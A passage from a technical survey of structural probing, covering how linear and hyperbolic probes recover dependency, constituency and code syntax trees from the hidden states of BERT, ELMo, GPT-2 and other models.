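| ELMo's context-free vectors | 26.8% | 0.44 | 54.3% | 0.56 |
| Weighted averages of those vectors | 51.7% | 0.61 | 54.3% | 0.56 |
| Untrained ELMo layer | 59.8% | 0.73 | 64.4% | 0.75 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% | 0.83 | 86.5% | 0.87 |
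| BERT-base, layer 7 of 12 | 79.8% | 0.85 | 88.0% | 0.87 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 of 24 | 82.5% | 0.86 | 89.4% | 0.88 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 of 24 | 81.7% | 0.87 | 90.1% | 0.89 |

Training the language model makes a large difference. The probe recovers 17 percentage points more of the edges from ELMo's trained layer than from the untrained one. The depth scores call for more caution, since the probe can identify the root in 54% of sentences from context-free vectors alone. This is probably because the root is usually a verb, which can be recognized from the word itself.

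The structural probe reads dependency trees best from layers near the middle of BERT. Agarwal and colleagues trained structural probes on 32 models and found that the best layer was in the first half of the network for most of them.

None of these scores tests whether the square is the right function of distance. Taking the square root of every prediction would not change their order, so the minimum spanning tree and the correlations would stay the same. Hewitt and Manning preferred the square because probes trained with it scored better. They suspected this might be partly because of how each function affects training.

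### Sixty-four dimensions for every sentence

Hewitt and Manning also varied k, the number of dimensions that B maps into. The share of recovered edges stopped rising beyond 64 or 128 dimensions. This limit was about the same for ELMo, BERT-base and BERT-large, and they had no explanation for this. Sixty-four remains a common choice. In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026), Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues used 64 dimensions for five models, from BERT-base to GPT-J (six billion parameters). *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) follows the same procedure.

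A Pythagorean embedding needs one dimension per edge, so 64 dimensions can hold an exact copy of any tree with up to 65 nodes, which is enough for nearly all sentences. Fitting a single short sentence is trivial. Its hidden states have far more dimensions than the sentence has words, so they are almost certainly linearly independent, and a linear map can send linearly independent vectors to any points. For any tree over the five words of "The chef bought fresh bread", correct or not, some B would therefore reproduce it exactly.

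The probe is informative because the same B has to work for all sentences, including ones that were not in its training data. B has 64 rows and 1,024 columns, which makes 65,536 adjustable numbers. A 25-word sentence has 300 distances to match, and the training set has tens of thousands of sentences. B cannot be tailored to each tree, so BERT's hidden states must already encode trees in much the same way in every sentence.

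Only edges within the same sentence have to be perpendicular, and only approximately. Edges in different sentences can share a direction. In a random branch embedding, where each edge has a random direction, the squared distance in 64 dimensions has a standard deviation of about 18% of the tree distance. That is imprecise, but it may be enough to tell neighbours from distant words.

### Edges of unequal length

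In an exact Pythagorean embedding, every edge has squared length 1. Coenen and colleagues applied Hewitt and Manning's matrix to layer 16 of BERT-large and averaged the squared edge lengths for each grammatical relation. The averages ranged from about 1.2 to 2.5. The shortest edges included those from a verb to its particle, as in "gave up", and from a verb to an adverbial clause. The longest included those within fixed expressions and between a passive verb and its auxiliary, as in "was sold".

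Some excess length is expected. If each word's position has an independent random error, all squared distances grow by a similar amount on average, which is proportionally largest for the shortest ones. But error of the same size everywhere would not make some relations twice as long as others. Coenen and colleagues suggest that BERT's representation of syntax has a quantitative side that dependency grammar lacks. The differences could also come from the probe, which has to fit all relations at once.

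Coenen and colleagues also plotted the points in two dimensions and found prepositions unexpectedly close to the words they relate to. For one sentence, they compared BERT's arrangement with an exact Pythagorean embedding, a random branch embedding and a completely random arrangement. BERT's arrangement looked much like the two tree embeddings and unlike the completely random one, but they compared them only by eye.

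In a set of examples, Stanford NLP put more and more plural nouns between a singular subject and its verb, and the probe kept the subject and verb close together each time. But it also made errors in the tree itself, such as attaching "the" to a verb, which no ordinary parser would do.

### Separating rotation from scaling

B mixes two operations, choosing directions and weighting them. Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020), in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, separated them with the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as

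B = U D Vᵀ

U and V only rotate or reflect the space, while D scales each coordinate by its own factor. U is applied last and doesn't change distances, so it can be left out. The remaining probe applies Vᵀ to the hidden states and then D. Coordinates with a factor of zero don't affect the prediction, so the number of nonzero factors is the number of dimensions the probe uses.

This orthogonal probe can represent the same distances as the ordinary structural probe. On BERT-large and a different collection of English sentences, its distance correlation was 0.842, against 0.843 for the ordinary probe. Scaling without the rotation reached only 0.513. The directions that matter for syntax are therefore not the individual coordinates of BERT's hidden states.

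Most of the scales went to zero during training, although nothing in the basic training objective rewarded this. The distance probe kept 189 of 1,024 dimensions and the depth probe 137, and deleting the rest made no difference. Limisiewicz and Mareček then added a penalty for using dimensions:

| | Distance: dimensions used | Distance correlation | Depth: dimensions used | Depth correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
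| No penalty | 189 | 0.842 | 137 | 0.858 |
| Weak penalty | 76 | 0.835 | 26 | 0.856 |
| Medium penalty | 21 | 0.784 | 2 | 0.832 |
| Strong penalty | 14 | 0.746 | 1 | 0.822 |

Some 76 dimensions are enough for nearly the full distance correlation, which is consistent with Hewitt and Manning's plateau. Ordering words roughly by depth takes only one direction, so depth comes close to being a feature in the linear representation hypothesis's sense. Tree distance does not, because it relates two words and needs dozens of dimensions.

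Separating rotation from scaling also let researchers compare syntax with other structures. Limisiewicz and Mareček trained one rotation shared by several tasks, with different scales for each task. The tasks included predicting distances in WordNet, a large taxonomy of English words. In layer 16, the probes for syntactic distance and depth used 126 and 62 dimensions, of which they shared 48. Neither shared any dimensions with the WordNet probes. Syntax did overlap with word position, which is unsurprising because nearby words often share an edge. In BERT's top layer, the separation between syntax and WordNet almost disappeared. Coenen and colleagues had found signs of a similar separation between the structural probe and a probe for word senses.

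### Finding trees or learning to parse

A sceptic could say that BERT's vectors supply only clues, such as parts of speech and word positions, and that the probe learns to combine them into trees when B is trained on 40,000 annotated sentences. The high scores would then be partly due to that training.

Hewitt and Manning's defence was that B did not learn to parse when they gave it other informative vectors. With ELMo's context-free vectors, or with averages of them that weight nearby words more heavily, B did worse than the rule of linking neighbouring words, or barely better. This shows that B cannot build good trees from word identities and a weighted average of the surrounding words. But BERT's vectors might still contain better clues that fall short of a tree, and B might use those to build one.

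Control tasks address the question more directly. Hewitt and Liang made one for dependencies by randomly assigning each word in the vocabulary one of three heads: itself, the first word of the sentence or the last. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. On ELMo's first layer, a bilinear probe, which scores each possible head with a single matrix, chose the right head for 89.0% of words on the real task and 82.4% on the control task, so its selectivity was only 6.6 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control task, so it learned the random assignments slightly better than the grammar. Probes that predict heads can evidently memorise a great deal. But Hewitt and Liang did not test the structural probe, whose matrix has to fit the distances between all pairs of words.

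Limisiewicz and Mareček tested for memorisation by training structural probes on randomly generated trees. They measured the distance correlation on the training sentences, where memorising would help most. The ordinary structural probe reached 0.24, compared with 0.84 for real trees in unseen sentences. They think even the 0.24 may come partly from general properties of trees. For example, two words that share a neighbour are always at distance 2. The result makes memorisation an unlikely explanation for the probe's success. However, random trees follow no rule, so the control doesn't show whether the probe would learn a parsing rule from suitable clues.

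*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks look nothing like language. In a control task for parts of speech, "love" would always have the same label, whereas in English it can be a noun or a verb. The best possible model for such a task memorises each word's label, so the task may measure a skill that has little to do with parsing.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that only the probe can learn a random task. Its method, which prompts the language model to output the labels, reached 74.48% on a random part-of-speech task. That made it the least selective method in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although another test in the same paper suggested the opposite. If the model can help with the random task, a high score on that task does not prove that the probe is powerful.

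*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with description length, roughly the number of bits needed to transmit the correct labels to someone who already has the hidden states. A probe that reaches high accuracy only after a lot of learning then scores worse than one that finds the labels easily. Control tasks are still used, though, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents selectivity as the check on a probe's accuracy.

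### The same matrix with a parser's objective

Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, questioned why a probe should differ from a parser at all. They kept the matrix B, and so the number of parameters, but trained it with the structured perceptron loss, which is used to train ordinary parsers. This loss is the sum of the predicted distances along the true edges minus the sum along the edges of the minimum spanning tree. In the example above, both sums are 4.4, so the loss is zero even though every distance is slightly wrong. If the predicted distance between "bought" and "bread" were 1.8, the sums would be 4.8 for the true edges and 4.7 for the spanning tree, so the loss would be 0.1 and training would adjust B to reduce it.

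Hall Maudslay and colleagues compared the parser and the structural probe on the last layer of a multilingual BERT in nine languages. The parser had the higher UUAS in seven of them, by 11.1 points in English, but the structural probe had the higher distance correlation in all nine. Each method did better on the measure closer to its training objective. The parser is trained only to place neighbours in the tree closer together than other words, while the structural probe is trained to match the longer distances too.

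They then replaced each method's raw distances with the distances in the tree it predicted. The average gap in correlation shrank to 0.0006, in the parser's favour. They concluded that researchers should prefer UUAS unless someone can justify using the correlation, and that the parser is the better tool for finding syntax.

One of Hall Maudslay and colleagues' reviewers objected that building the tree into a probe's objective makes it impossible to tell whether the hidden states themselves contain trees. They replied that the structural probe also learns from the annotated trees, only in the form of distances. This is true of the training data, but the two objectives test different claims. Hewitt and Manning had already conceded to their own reviewers that other probes would parse better. They were testing the strict hypothesis that a single measure of distance on the space gives the tree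 distance between every pair of words. Their objective tests this because, unlike a parser's objective, it fits all the distances.

The parser's higher UUAS confirms in practice that recovering edges is not evidence of a Pythagorean embedding, since a matrix of the same size recovers more edges when it doesn't have to fit the longer distances. The distance correlation of 0.86 or 0.87 is better evidence for the geometry, but it measures only how well the order of the distances is preserved. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) found in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* that both methods do worse when nonsense words replace the real ones, so some of what they read from BERT is meaning.

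### How the tree builds up across layers

A probe on one layer shows the tree only at that layer. *Derivational Probing* (2025) uses structural probes to trace how the tree develops from layer to layer. For each layer, it trains a probe on a weighted average of all hidden states up to that layer and records the UUAS. The expected layer of a part of the tree is the average layer at which its score improves, weighted by the size of the improvement. If a score rises by 20 points at layer 2 and by 10 points at layer 5, the expected layer is (20 × 2 + 10 × 5)/30 = 3.

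The study used 50,000 single-clause sentences from Wikipedia, with trees from an automatic parser. It compared the edges inside phrases, such as a subject or an object, with the main structure, meaning the edges that join the main verb to its direct dependents. In "The chef bought fresh bread", the edge between "fresh" and "bread" is inside a phrase, while those from "bought" to "chef" and "bread" belong to the main structure. In both versions of BERT, the main structure had the highest expected layer in all four types of sentence, so BERT appears to assemble the tree from the bottom up. But the main verb's edges also tend to span more words than edges inside a phrase, so the order may partly reflect distance in the sentence.

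In GPT-2, which processes text from left to right and cannot use later words, phrases and the main structure emerged at about the same layers.

*Derivational Probing* also relates when the main structure forms to errors in grammar. The test sentences had a noun between subject and verb, as in "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes", and BERT had to give this version a higher probability than one with "avoids". The main structure tended to form earlier in BERT-base's failures than in its successes, but later in BERT-large's failures. The study proposes that there is a best time in between. However, BERT-base failed on only 16 of 1,000 sentences and BERT-large on 17, and the study did not test whether changing the timing affects the errors.

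## Which tree a probe recovers and which relations it misses

A UUAS of 80% means that a probe found four out of five edges in trees that linguists drew by a particular set of rules. Other linguists would have drawn some of those edges differently. The score also doesn't show which edges the probe missed, and some kinds are much harder for it to find than others.

### Two dependency trees for one sentence

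Universal Dependencies (UD), which annotates many languages by one set of rules, links content words directly. In "The dog has chased the cat from the room", "room" depends on "chased", and "from" attaches to "room" as a marker. Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD) lets function words be heads of content words, so "room" depends on "from", "from" depends on "chased", and the auxiliary "has" is the root of the sentence.

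| Word | Head in UD | Depth in UD | Head in SUD | Depth in SUD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| has | chased | 1 | none (root) | 0 |
| chased | none (root) | 0 | has | 1 |
| from | room | 2 | chased | 2 |
| room | chased | 1 | from | 3 |

Both trees are valid. Many languages express "from" with a case ending, so UD's rule gives similar trees to sentences with similar meanings across languages, while SUD's rule shows their differences in form. The Penn Treebank trees that Hewitt and Manning used follow a third scheme, which treats auxiliaries as UD does and prepositions as SUD does.

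In *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020) trained structural probes on UD and SUD trees for the same sentences in 13 languages. They used a multilingual BERT and a separate ELMo for each language, combined the predicted distances and depths into directed trees, and counted how many words had the right head. With a weighted average of BERT's layers, the probe scored 4 points higher on UD than on SUD. In the middle layers, the gap exceeded 10 points for Italian and Japanese, but in some layers the probe scored higher on SUD for Basque, Turkish and, to a lesser extent, Finnish.

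The probe may recover UD trees better than SUD trees because UD trees are flatter. The longest path from the root to a leaf averages 4.2 edges in the UD trees and 5.9 in the SUD trees. Kulmizev and colleagues found that the more height a language's trees gain under SUD, the larger the probe's advantage for UD, with a correlation of 0.82. An ordinary parser built on BERT did about equally well on both, with 89.9% for UD and 89.6% for SUD, so SUD trees are harder for the structural probe but not harder to learn in general. The experiment cannot show whether BERT's hidden states are closer to UD or whether a probe that has to match squared distances fits flat trees better.

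### Accuracy by grammatical relation

Treebanks also record the grammatical relation each edge represents, such as subject or object. In August 2026, Vigneaux and colleagues used these relations to break down the structural probe's UUAS, computing the share of edges the probe recovers for each of 42 relations in the Penn Treebank.

The probe did best on relations with set wording, such as those in fixed expressions like "up to" and those linking a passive verb to its auxiliary. It did worst on edges that join two clauses, such as the edge from "burned" to "forgot" in "the cookies burned because I forgot them in the oven", or the looser link between the halves of "I learned my lesson: don't forget to set the timer". It recovered objects better than subjects. Rarity does not explain the ranking, because adverbial clauses, as in the cookie example, are about as common in the development data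 as passive auxiliaries (293 edges against 286).

Coenen and colleagues found that fixed expressions and passive auxiliaries were also among the relations with the longest edges in BERT-large. The two findings are compatible, because the probe can recover a long edge if the competing connections are longer.

In all five main models, average accuracy drops steeply over the first few words of distance between head and dependent, then levels off. For adjectives, 90% of edges span at most two words, compared with 17 for adverbial clauses. The effect of distance also varies by relation. Accuracy on negation falls almost exactly in line with the logarithm of the distance, whereas accuracy on clausal complements, as in "I think he needs cookies", hardly falls at all.

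The second factor is the variety of words that can serve as head. Vigneaux and colleagues measured it with a version of entropy that takes similarity into account:

H = −Σ p(x) log₂ Σ s(x, y) p(y)

The outer sum runs over all head words x and the inner sum over all head words y. p is the share of the relation's edges that have a given head, and s is the similarity of two words' vectors, from 0 to 1. Suppose a relation has two equally common heads. If their similarity is 0, the inner sum is 0.5 for each and H is 1 bit. If their similarity is 0.8, the inner sum is 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.9 for each and H is about 0.15 bits.

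For BERT-base, the best linear prediction of a relation's accuracy was

1.045 − 0.252 × (mean log distance) + 0.163 × (spread of log distance) − 0.082 × H

where the spread is the standard deviation. Doubling every distance in a relation thus corresponds to a drop of about 17 percentage points, and one more bit of head diversity to a drop of about 8. The spread has a positive sign because, for a given average, relations with more varied distances have more of the short edges that the probe finds easily. The table gives the same calculation for the other models, along with a control.

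| Model | UUAS | Mean log distance | Spread | Head diversity | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 81.5% | −0.252 | +0.163 | −0.082 | 74% |
| DeBERTa-v3-base | 78.8% | −0.226 | +0.186 | −0.067 | 61% |
| ModernBERT-base | 76.2% | −0.216 | +0.103 | −0.056 | 70% |
| GPT-2 | 77.6% | −0.218 | +0.143 | −0.076 | 74% |
| GPT-J | 78.3% | −0.193 | +0.125 | −0.069 | 75% |
| RoBERTa trained on shuffled sentences | 9.3% | −0.002 | −0.060 | +0.014 | 20% |

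The effect of head diversity is evidence about how abstract the recovered tree is. Linguists treat the object relation as the same whatever the verb. If hidden states encoded it that abstractly, a wide range of verbs should not make it harder for a probe to recover. Diversity among the dependents had no comparable effect. Vigneaux and colleagues suspect that this difference is related to attention, the mechanism transformers use to pass information between words. In BERT, the attention components associated with syntax mostly link a dependent to its head, and this may be harder when the possible heads have very different vectors. The researchers did not test this explanation, and the regression covers only 42 relations.

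As a control, Vigneaux and colleagues probed a version of RoBERTa that other researchers had trained on sentences with the words in random order. Distance and head diversity no longer predicted accuracy as they had before, and fixed expressions fell from the top of the ranking to near the bottom. Vigneaux and colleagues conclude that the two effects do not come from the treebank or the scoring method. The control is weaker evidence than it appears, because the probe's UUAS on this model was only 9.3%, which left little accuracy for distance or diversity to explain. A tree drawn at random over 21 words would do as well, since it contains about 10% of the true edges.

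### Distant words, deep words and unexpected words

Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, also found that accuracy falls with word distance in BERT-large and two models with seven billion parameters, Llama 2 and Mistral. Accuracy also fell as the head's depth in the tree increased. For heads at depth 10, the trained probe did about as well as distances between the raw hidden states. Surprisal, which is higher when the model gives a word a lower probability in its context, made almost no difference.

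These factors tend to occur together in natural text, so Diego-Simón and colleagues generated 80,000 sentences that vary them separately. Adverbs between subject and verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", increase the distance without adding another noun. A distance of three words lowered accuracy on the subject–verb edge by about 40 points. In nested clauses, the most deeply embedded subject and verb are the closest together. In "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", "fox" and "protects" are adjacent, while "mouse" and "moves" are nine words apart. The probe did better on the inner pairs despite their depth.

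A noun next to the verb can also mislead the probe. In sentences like "The mouse by the cat moves", it tended to link "moves" to both "mouse" and "cat". It made this mistake more often when the nouns were both singular or both plural, so "The mouse by the cats moves" would be easier. In the Stanford NLP examples, the probe kept a singular subject close to its verb despite several nouns in between, but those nouns were plural, which made the task easier. The examples also came from BERT, and Diego-Simón and colleagues found the problem somewhat milder in BERT than in models that read only from left to right.

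The misses could come from the model or the probe. Adjacent pairs dominate the training data, which may bias the probe towards nearby pairs. The model may also store syntax in a curved arrangement that a linear map distorts, or may not represent distant relations at all. One comparison suggests that the probe is at least partly responsible. On the sentences with adverbs, accuracy fell more slowly for the polar probe, which also learns the direction and type of each edge, than for the structural probe. Both probes used the same hidden states, so these must have contained information about distant pairs that the structural probe failed to use.

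### Structure outside the probe's target

A probe can also pick up distinctions that its training trees do not contain. In May 2026, *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* tested this with questions such as these:

- What did she see him eat?
- What did she expect him to eat?
- What did she think he ate?

In all three, UD puts the embedded subject ("him" or "he") one edge away from the embedded verb. Chen and Chin trained structural probes on UD trees for 13 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They then measured the predicted distance between these two words in 1,000 sets of three questions. A probe that captured only UD distance would predict the same distance for every question.

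Instead, compared with the first question, the distance was longer in the infinitival clause ("him to eat") and shorter in the finite clause ("he ate"). This held in most layers of all 13 models. The median increases were 0.08 to 0.31 and the median decreases were 0.10 to 0.29, against a baseline of roughly 2 to 3. The extra word "to" could explain the longer distance but not the shorter one, because the pronoun and verb are adjacent in both "him eat" and "he ate".

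Chen and Chin explain the two shifts using Noam Chomsky's phase theory, in which the grammar builds a sentence in stages, called phases, and closes off most of each phase once it is complete. A finite clause is a phase, so "he" and "ate" belong to one completed unit. In the infinitival clause, the verb is inside a smaller phase, the subject is at the edge of that phase, and no larger embedded phase contains both. The two shifts follow if models represent words in the same completed phase as more alike. This is an added assumption, since phase theory describes grammatical operations and makes no predictions about vectors.

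The three questions also have different main verbs, so Chen and Chin repeated the comparison with "expect" in both clause types: "What did she expect he ate?" and "What did she expect him to eat?" The infinitival distance was again larger in all 13 models, but the word "to" alone could account for that difference. The shortening in the finite clause, which word distance could not explain, disappeared in 4 of the 13 models, where the median finite distance was slightly longer than the baseline.

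The strongest evidence comes from changing a model's hidden states while keeping the input words the same. Chen and Chin ran a model on an infinitival question and, in an early layer, replaced the hidden state of the main verb ("expect") with that of a verb from the matching finite question ("think"). They then measured the distance between "him" and "eat" in later layers. They predicted that this distance would fall, and that the reverse swap would make it rise. Both predictions held in 10 models, but in the other three the first swap increased the distance. They also predicted that each swap would have the opposite effect on the distance between "what" and the embedded subject, and all four predictions held in 8 models. The distances typically changed by 0.2 to 0.6, and swaps between verbs that take the same kind of clause had smaller effects.

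The swaps show that the hidden states of "him" and "eat" depend on the kind of clause the main verb calls for, and that this affects the directions the probe uses for tree distance. The probe's space therefore contains structure that is not in the UD tree. It is less certain that this structure consists of phases. The later words may just carry information about which complement the main verb usually takes, and Chen and Chin present phases as one possible account. They did not test whether the swaps change what the model writes.

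### Syntax or word meaning

Word meanings often reveal a sentence's syntax tree. Anyone who knows what "dog", "chase" and "cat" mean can guess which of them are connected without using grammar. To remove this clue, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell replaced words in English test sentences with invented English-looking words, such as "provicated", while keeping the endings, parts of speech and trees the same. They named the resulting sentences after "Jabberwocky", Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem.

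The probes had been trained on normal sentences. With the parser's objective, UUAS fell by an average of 15.4 points across BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, although BERT still beat the best baseline by 20.4 points. With the structural probe, scored by distance correlation, BERT's already small lead over a baseline that ignores the words and predicts the most common tree for each sentence length shrank from 0.078 to 0.037. GPT-2 did slightly worse than a baseline that links neighbouring words.

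The probes may have learned to rely on meaning because it helps on normal sentences, so Hall Maudslay and Cotterell do not conclude that the models lack syntax. A model has also had no chance to learn how invented words are used in sentences. Arps, Samih and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models*, avoided this problem by swapping in real words from similar grammatical contexts. They trained their probe to identify the smallest phrase containing two given words. On RoBERTa, accuracy fell from 84.4% on the original text to 73.7% when they trained and tested the probe on text with two thirds of the words replaced. A BERT with random weights lost nearly as much accuracy, so most of the drop does not reflect meanings learned in training.

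Some of the sentences with replaced words were also ungrammatical, which could itself lower scores. In *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks*, Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues (2023) added rules for agreement and word forms to build nonsense treebanks in five languages. Native speakers judged 73 to 87% of a sample from three of the languages grammatical, compared with at most 36% for an earlier method. Dependency probes kept most of their accuracy on these sentences, though they lost more with left-to-right models than with models like BERT. Together with the weak effect of surprisal, this suggests that probes work fairly well on familiar words in absurd combinations, and that part of the larger drop on "Jabberwocky" sentences comes from the strangeness of the words themselves.

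### Trees whose inner nodes have no token

The structural probe compares hidden states, which the phrases in a constituency tree don't have. Converting the tree into a dependency tree loses information. In the Penn Treebank, only 54% of the word groups in the constituency trees also appear as groups in the dependency trees.

The usual solution represents phrases by labelling each gap between neighbouring words with the smallest phrase that contains both words, called their lowest common ancestor. In "The chef bought fresh bread", the four gaps belong to a noun phrase, the whole sentence, the verb phrase and another noun phrase, at depths 1, 0, 1 and 2. These labels and depths are enough to rebuild the tree. In a 2022 study, Arps and colleagues trained one linear classifier to predict the label for each gap, one for the change in depth from the previous gap, and one for phrases that consist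 of a single word. They scored the rebuilt trees with F1, which combines the share of predicted phrases that are correct with the share of true phrases that the probe finds. The score was 82.6% for RoBERTa, compared with 51.4% for a BERT with random weights.

Program code has the same kind of tree. In the expression a * b + c, the five tokens are leaves, and two inner nodes, a product and a sum, show what belongs together. Hernández López, Weyssow and colleagues (2022), in *AST-Probe*, turn such a tree into lists of numbers and labels. They first make it binary by adding unlabelled helper nodes, so that the product consists of "a" and a helper with "*" and "b", and the sum consists of the product and a helper with "+" and "c". Each gap then gets the height of its lowest common ancestor, counted upwards from the leaves:

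| Gap | Lowest common ancestor | Height |
|---|---|---|
| a, * | product | 2 |
| *, b | helper | 1 |
| b, + | sum | 3 |
| +, c | helper | 1 |

Recovering the tree starts with splitting the expression at the largest height. The 3 separates "a * b" from "+ c", and the whole is labeled a sum. Within "a * b", the 2 separates "a" from "* b", and that part is labeled a product. Removing the helpers then restores the original tree. Only the order of the heights matters, so 20, 5, 90, 5 would give the same result. The expression a + b * c has the heights 4, 3, 2, 1 because multiplication binds more tightly. A third list holds labels for tokens that form a unit on their own, such as a "break" statement, and is empty here.

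The probe projects the hidden states onto a subspace and uses the squared distance between neighbouring tokens as the height of the gap. It reads a gap's label from the direction of the difference between the two tokens' vectors. With 128 dimensions, the best layers gave these F1 scores:

| Model | Python | JavaScript | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT with random weights | 37.1% | 36.4% | 46.9% |
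| RoBERTa, trained on ordinary text | 68.4% | 65.8% | 76.5% |
| GraphCodeBERT, trained on code | 75.5% | 72.0% | 82.2% |

RoBERTa comes surprisingly close to the model trained on code. Programming languages mark much of their structure explicitly with brackets, keywords and line breaks, so a general ability to track such marks may account for much of RoBERTa's result.

Hernández López and colleagues got their best scores with 64 to 128 of the 768 dimensions, and lower scores with more. Hewitt and Manning's scores levelled off at about the same number. Unlike the structural probe's matrix, the projection Hernández López and colleagues used cannot shrink individual directions, so a larger subspace adds information unrelated to syntax.

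Arps and colleagues predict labels without using distances, and the program probe needs only the right order of distances between neighbouring tokens, so neither probe tests whether the tokens form a Pythagorean embedding. Layer and Rhodes showed that leaves alone can form one.

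## Whether hyperbolic and kernel distances read trees better

The structural probe measures distance in flat space and has to square it to make trees fit. Some researchers kept the probe's matrix but measured distance in hyperbolic space, where trees fit almost exactly without squaring. Others kept the matrix and used kernels, which are non-linear measures of similarity. Both changes raise the scores, but it is unclear whether the higher scores reflect the geometry in which BERT stores syntax or only a probe that learns better.

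### Distance in the Poincaré ball

The Poincaré ball is a common way to give hyperbolic space coordinates. It contains all points less than 1 from the origin, and in two dimensions it is a disc. The distance between two points is

d(x, y) = arcosh(1 + 2|x − y|² / ((1 − |x|²)(1 − |y|²)))

where |x| is the ordinary length of x and arcosh is the inverse of the hyperbolic cosine. Near the edge the denominator approaches zero, so distances grow without limit. Going from the origin to a point at 0.1 covers a hyperbolic distance of 0.20. Going from 0.89 to 0.99 along the same radius covers 2.45, about twelve times as much for the same gap on paper.

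Hyperbolic space therefore has more room further from the centre, which suits trees. In the flat plane, a disc of radius 10 has an area of 314, so the 1,024 leaves of a binary tree of depth 10 have to crowd together. A disc of the same radius in the hyperbolic plane has an area of about 69,000.

The shortest route between two outlying points also bends towards the centre, much as a path between two leaves of a tree runs through the node where their branches meet. Put "chases" at the origin and its three neighbours, "cat", "mouse" and "quickly", around it at angles of 120°. In the flat plane this star has a distortion of 1.15 at any size. In the hyperbolic plane the distortion depends on how far out the leaves are:

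| Leaf's distance from the origin on paper | Hyperbolic length of an edge | Hyperbolic distance between two leaves | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 1.97 | 1.11 |
| 0.9 | 2.94 | 5.60 | 1.05 |
| 0.99 | 5.29 | 10.30 | 1.03 |
| 0.999 | 7.60 | 14.91 | 1.02 |

The route through "chases" is never more than 0.29 longer than the direct route. Lengthening the edges makes this difference negligible in proportion.

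### Any tree fits, at a price in precision

Rik Sarkar used this effect in 2011 to show that any tree can be embedded in the hyperbolic plane with distortion as close to 1 as one likes. *Representation Tradeoffs for Hyperbolic Embeddings* (De Sa, Gu and colleagues, 2018) describes the construction. It gives every edge the same hyperbolic length τ. It places the root at the origin and spaces the root's children evenly on a circle of radius τ around it. To place the next generation, it reflects the disc so that one of the children moves to the origin, which preserves hyperbolic distances. It then spaces that node's own children evenly around the circle, leaving one position for the parent, and undoes the reflection. Repeating this for every node completes the tree.

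If no node has more than k neighbours, a distortion of at most 1 + ε requires only that

τ = ((1 + ε)/ε) · 2 ln(2k/π)

For a binary tree, k is 3, and a distortion of 1.1 requires edges of length 14.2. In a binary tree of depth 10, the leaves then lie within 10⁻⁵⁵ of the disc's boundary. A 64-bit floating-point number holds about 16 significant digits, so a computer would round the leaves onto the boundary, which is infinitely far from every point inside the disc.

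De Sa and colleagues showed that the number of bits needed per coordinate in hyperbolic space grows in proportion to the largest distance, whereas in flat space it grows only with the logarithm of that distance. Their embedding of WordNet took almost 500 bits per number in two dimensions, or 32 bits in ten dimensions. For a tree, the number of bits grows in proportion to the longest path but only with the logarithm of the number of neighbours, and they proved that no other construction avoids this. Hyperbolic space is thus better suited to short, bushy hierarchies than to trees with long chains.

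Much of language researchers' interest in hyperbolic space goes back to *Poincaré Embeddings for Learning Hierarchical Representations* (Nickel and Kiela, 2017), which compared embeddings of WordNet's nouns in the Poincaré ball and in Euclidean space. Nickel and Kiela scored the embeddings by mean average precision, which is 1 if every word lies closer to all the categories above it than to any other word. With five dimensions, the Poincaré ball scored 0.82 and Euclidean space 0.02. With 200, the scores were 0.87 and 0.17.

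That comparison turned out to understate how well Euclidean space performs. In *Comparing Euclidean and Hyperbolic Embeddings on the WordNet Nouns Hypernymy Graph*, Bansal and Benton (2021) reran it with the original code and got 0.89 from both geometries at 50 dimensions. At 200 dimensions, Euclidean space scored slightly higher, 0.92 to 0.89. They suspect that the first study had confined its Euclidean points to a ball of radius 1, which only the Poincaré points need. When they imposed this limit, the Euclidean score at 50 dimensions fell to 0.11. The old result still appears in the literature, for instance in a 2025 survey, *Hyperbolic Large Language Models* by Patil, Zhang and colleagues.

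Hyperbolic space still has a large advantage when there are few dimensions. At 20 dimensions, Bansal and Benton measured 0.89 for hyperbolic space and 0.11 for Euclidean space. *Hierarchical Retrieval* (2025) also found hyperbolic space ahead at 16 dimensions under standard training, although it did not easily handle short and long distances together. But at the 64 dimensions that structural probes typically use, a lack of room in Euclidean space is no longer a reason to expect hyperbolic geometry.

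### The Poincaré probe

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2021) nevertheless tried it on syntax in *Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces*. Their Poincaré probe has two matrices, P and Q, with a fixed function between them:

1. P maps the hidden state h to a vector v = Ph with 64 numbers.
2. The exponential map moves v into the ball. It keeps the direction and replaces the length |v| with tanh |v|, which is always below 1.
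3. Q applies the hyperbolic version of a linear map.

The probe then predicts the tree distance between two words as the squared hyperbolic distance between their points. Chen and colleagues note that Q is redundant in theory and mainly stabilises training. The hyperbolic version of a linear map takes a point out of the ball, multiplies it by Q and puts it back, so the two matrices together do what the single matrix QP could do alone. The Poincaré probe therefore differs from a 64-dimensional structural probe only in how it measures distance.

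The table compares the two on the Penn Treebank.

| Vectors | UUAS, structural | UUAS, Poincaré | Distance correlation, structural | Distance correlation, Poincaré |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, context-free | 26.8% | 25.8% | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Word position only | 48.9% | 45.7% | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% | 79.8% | 0.83 | 0.87 |
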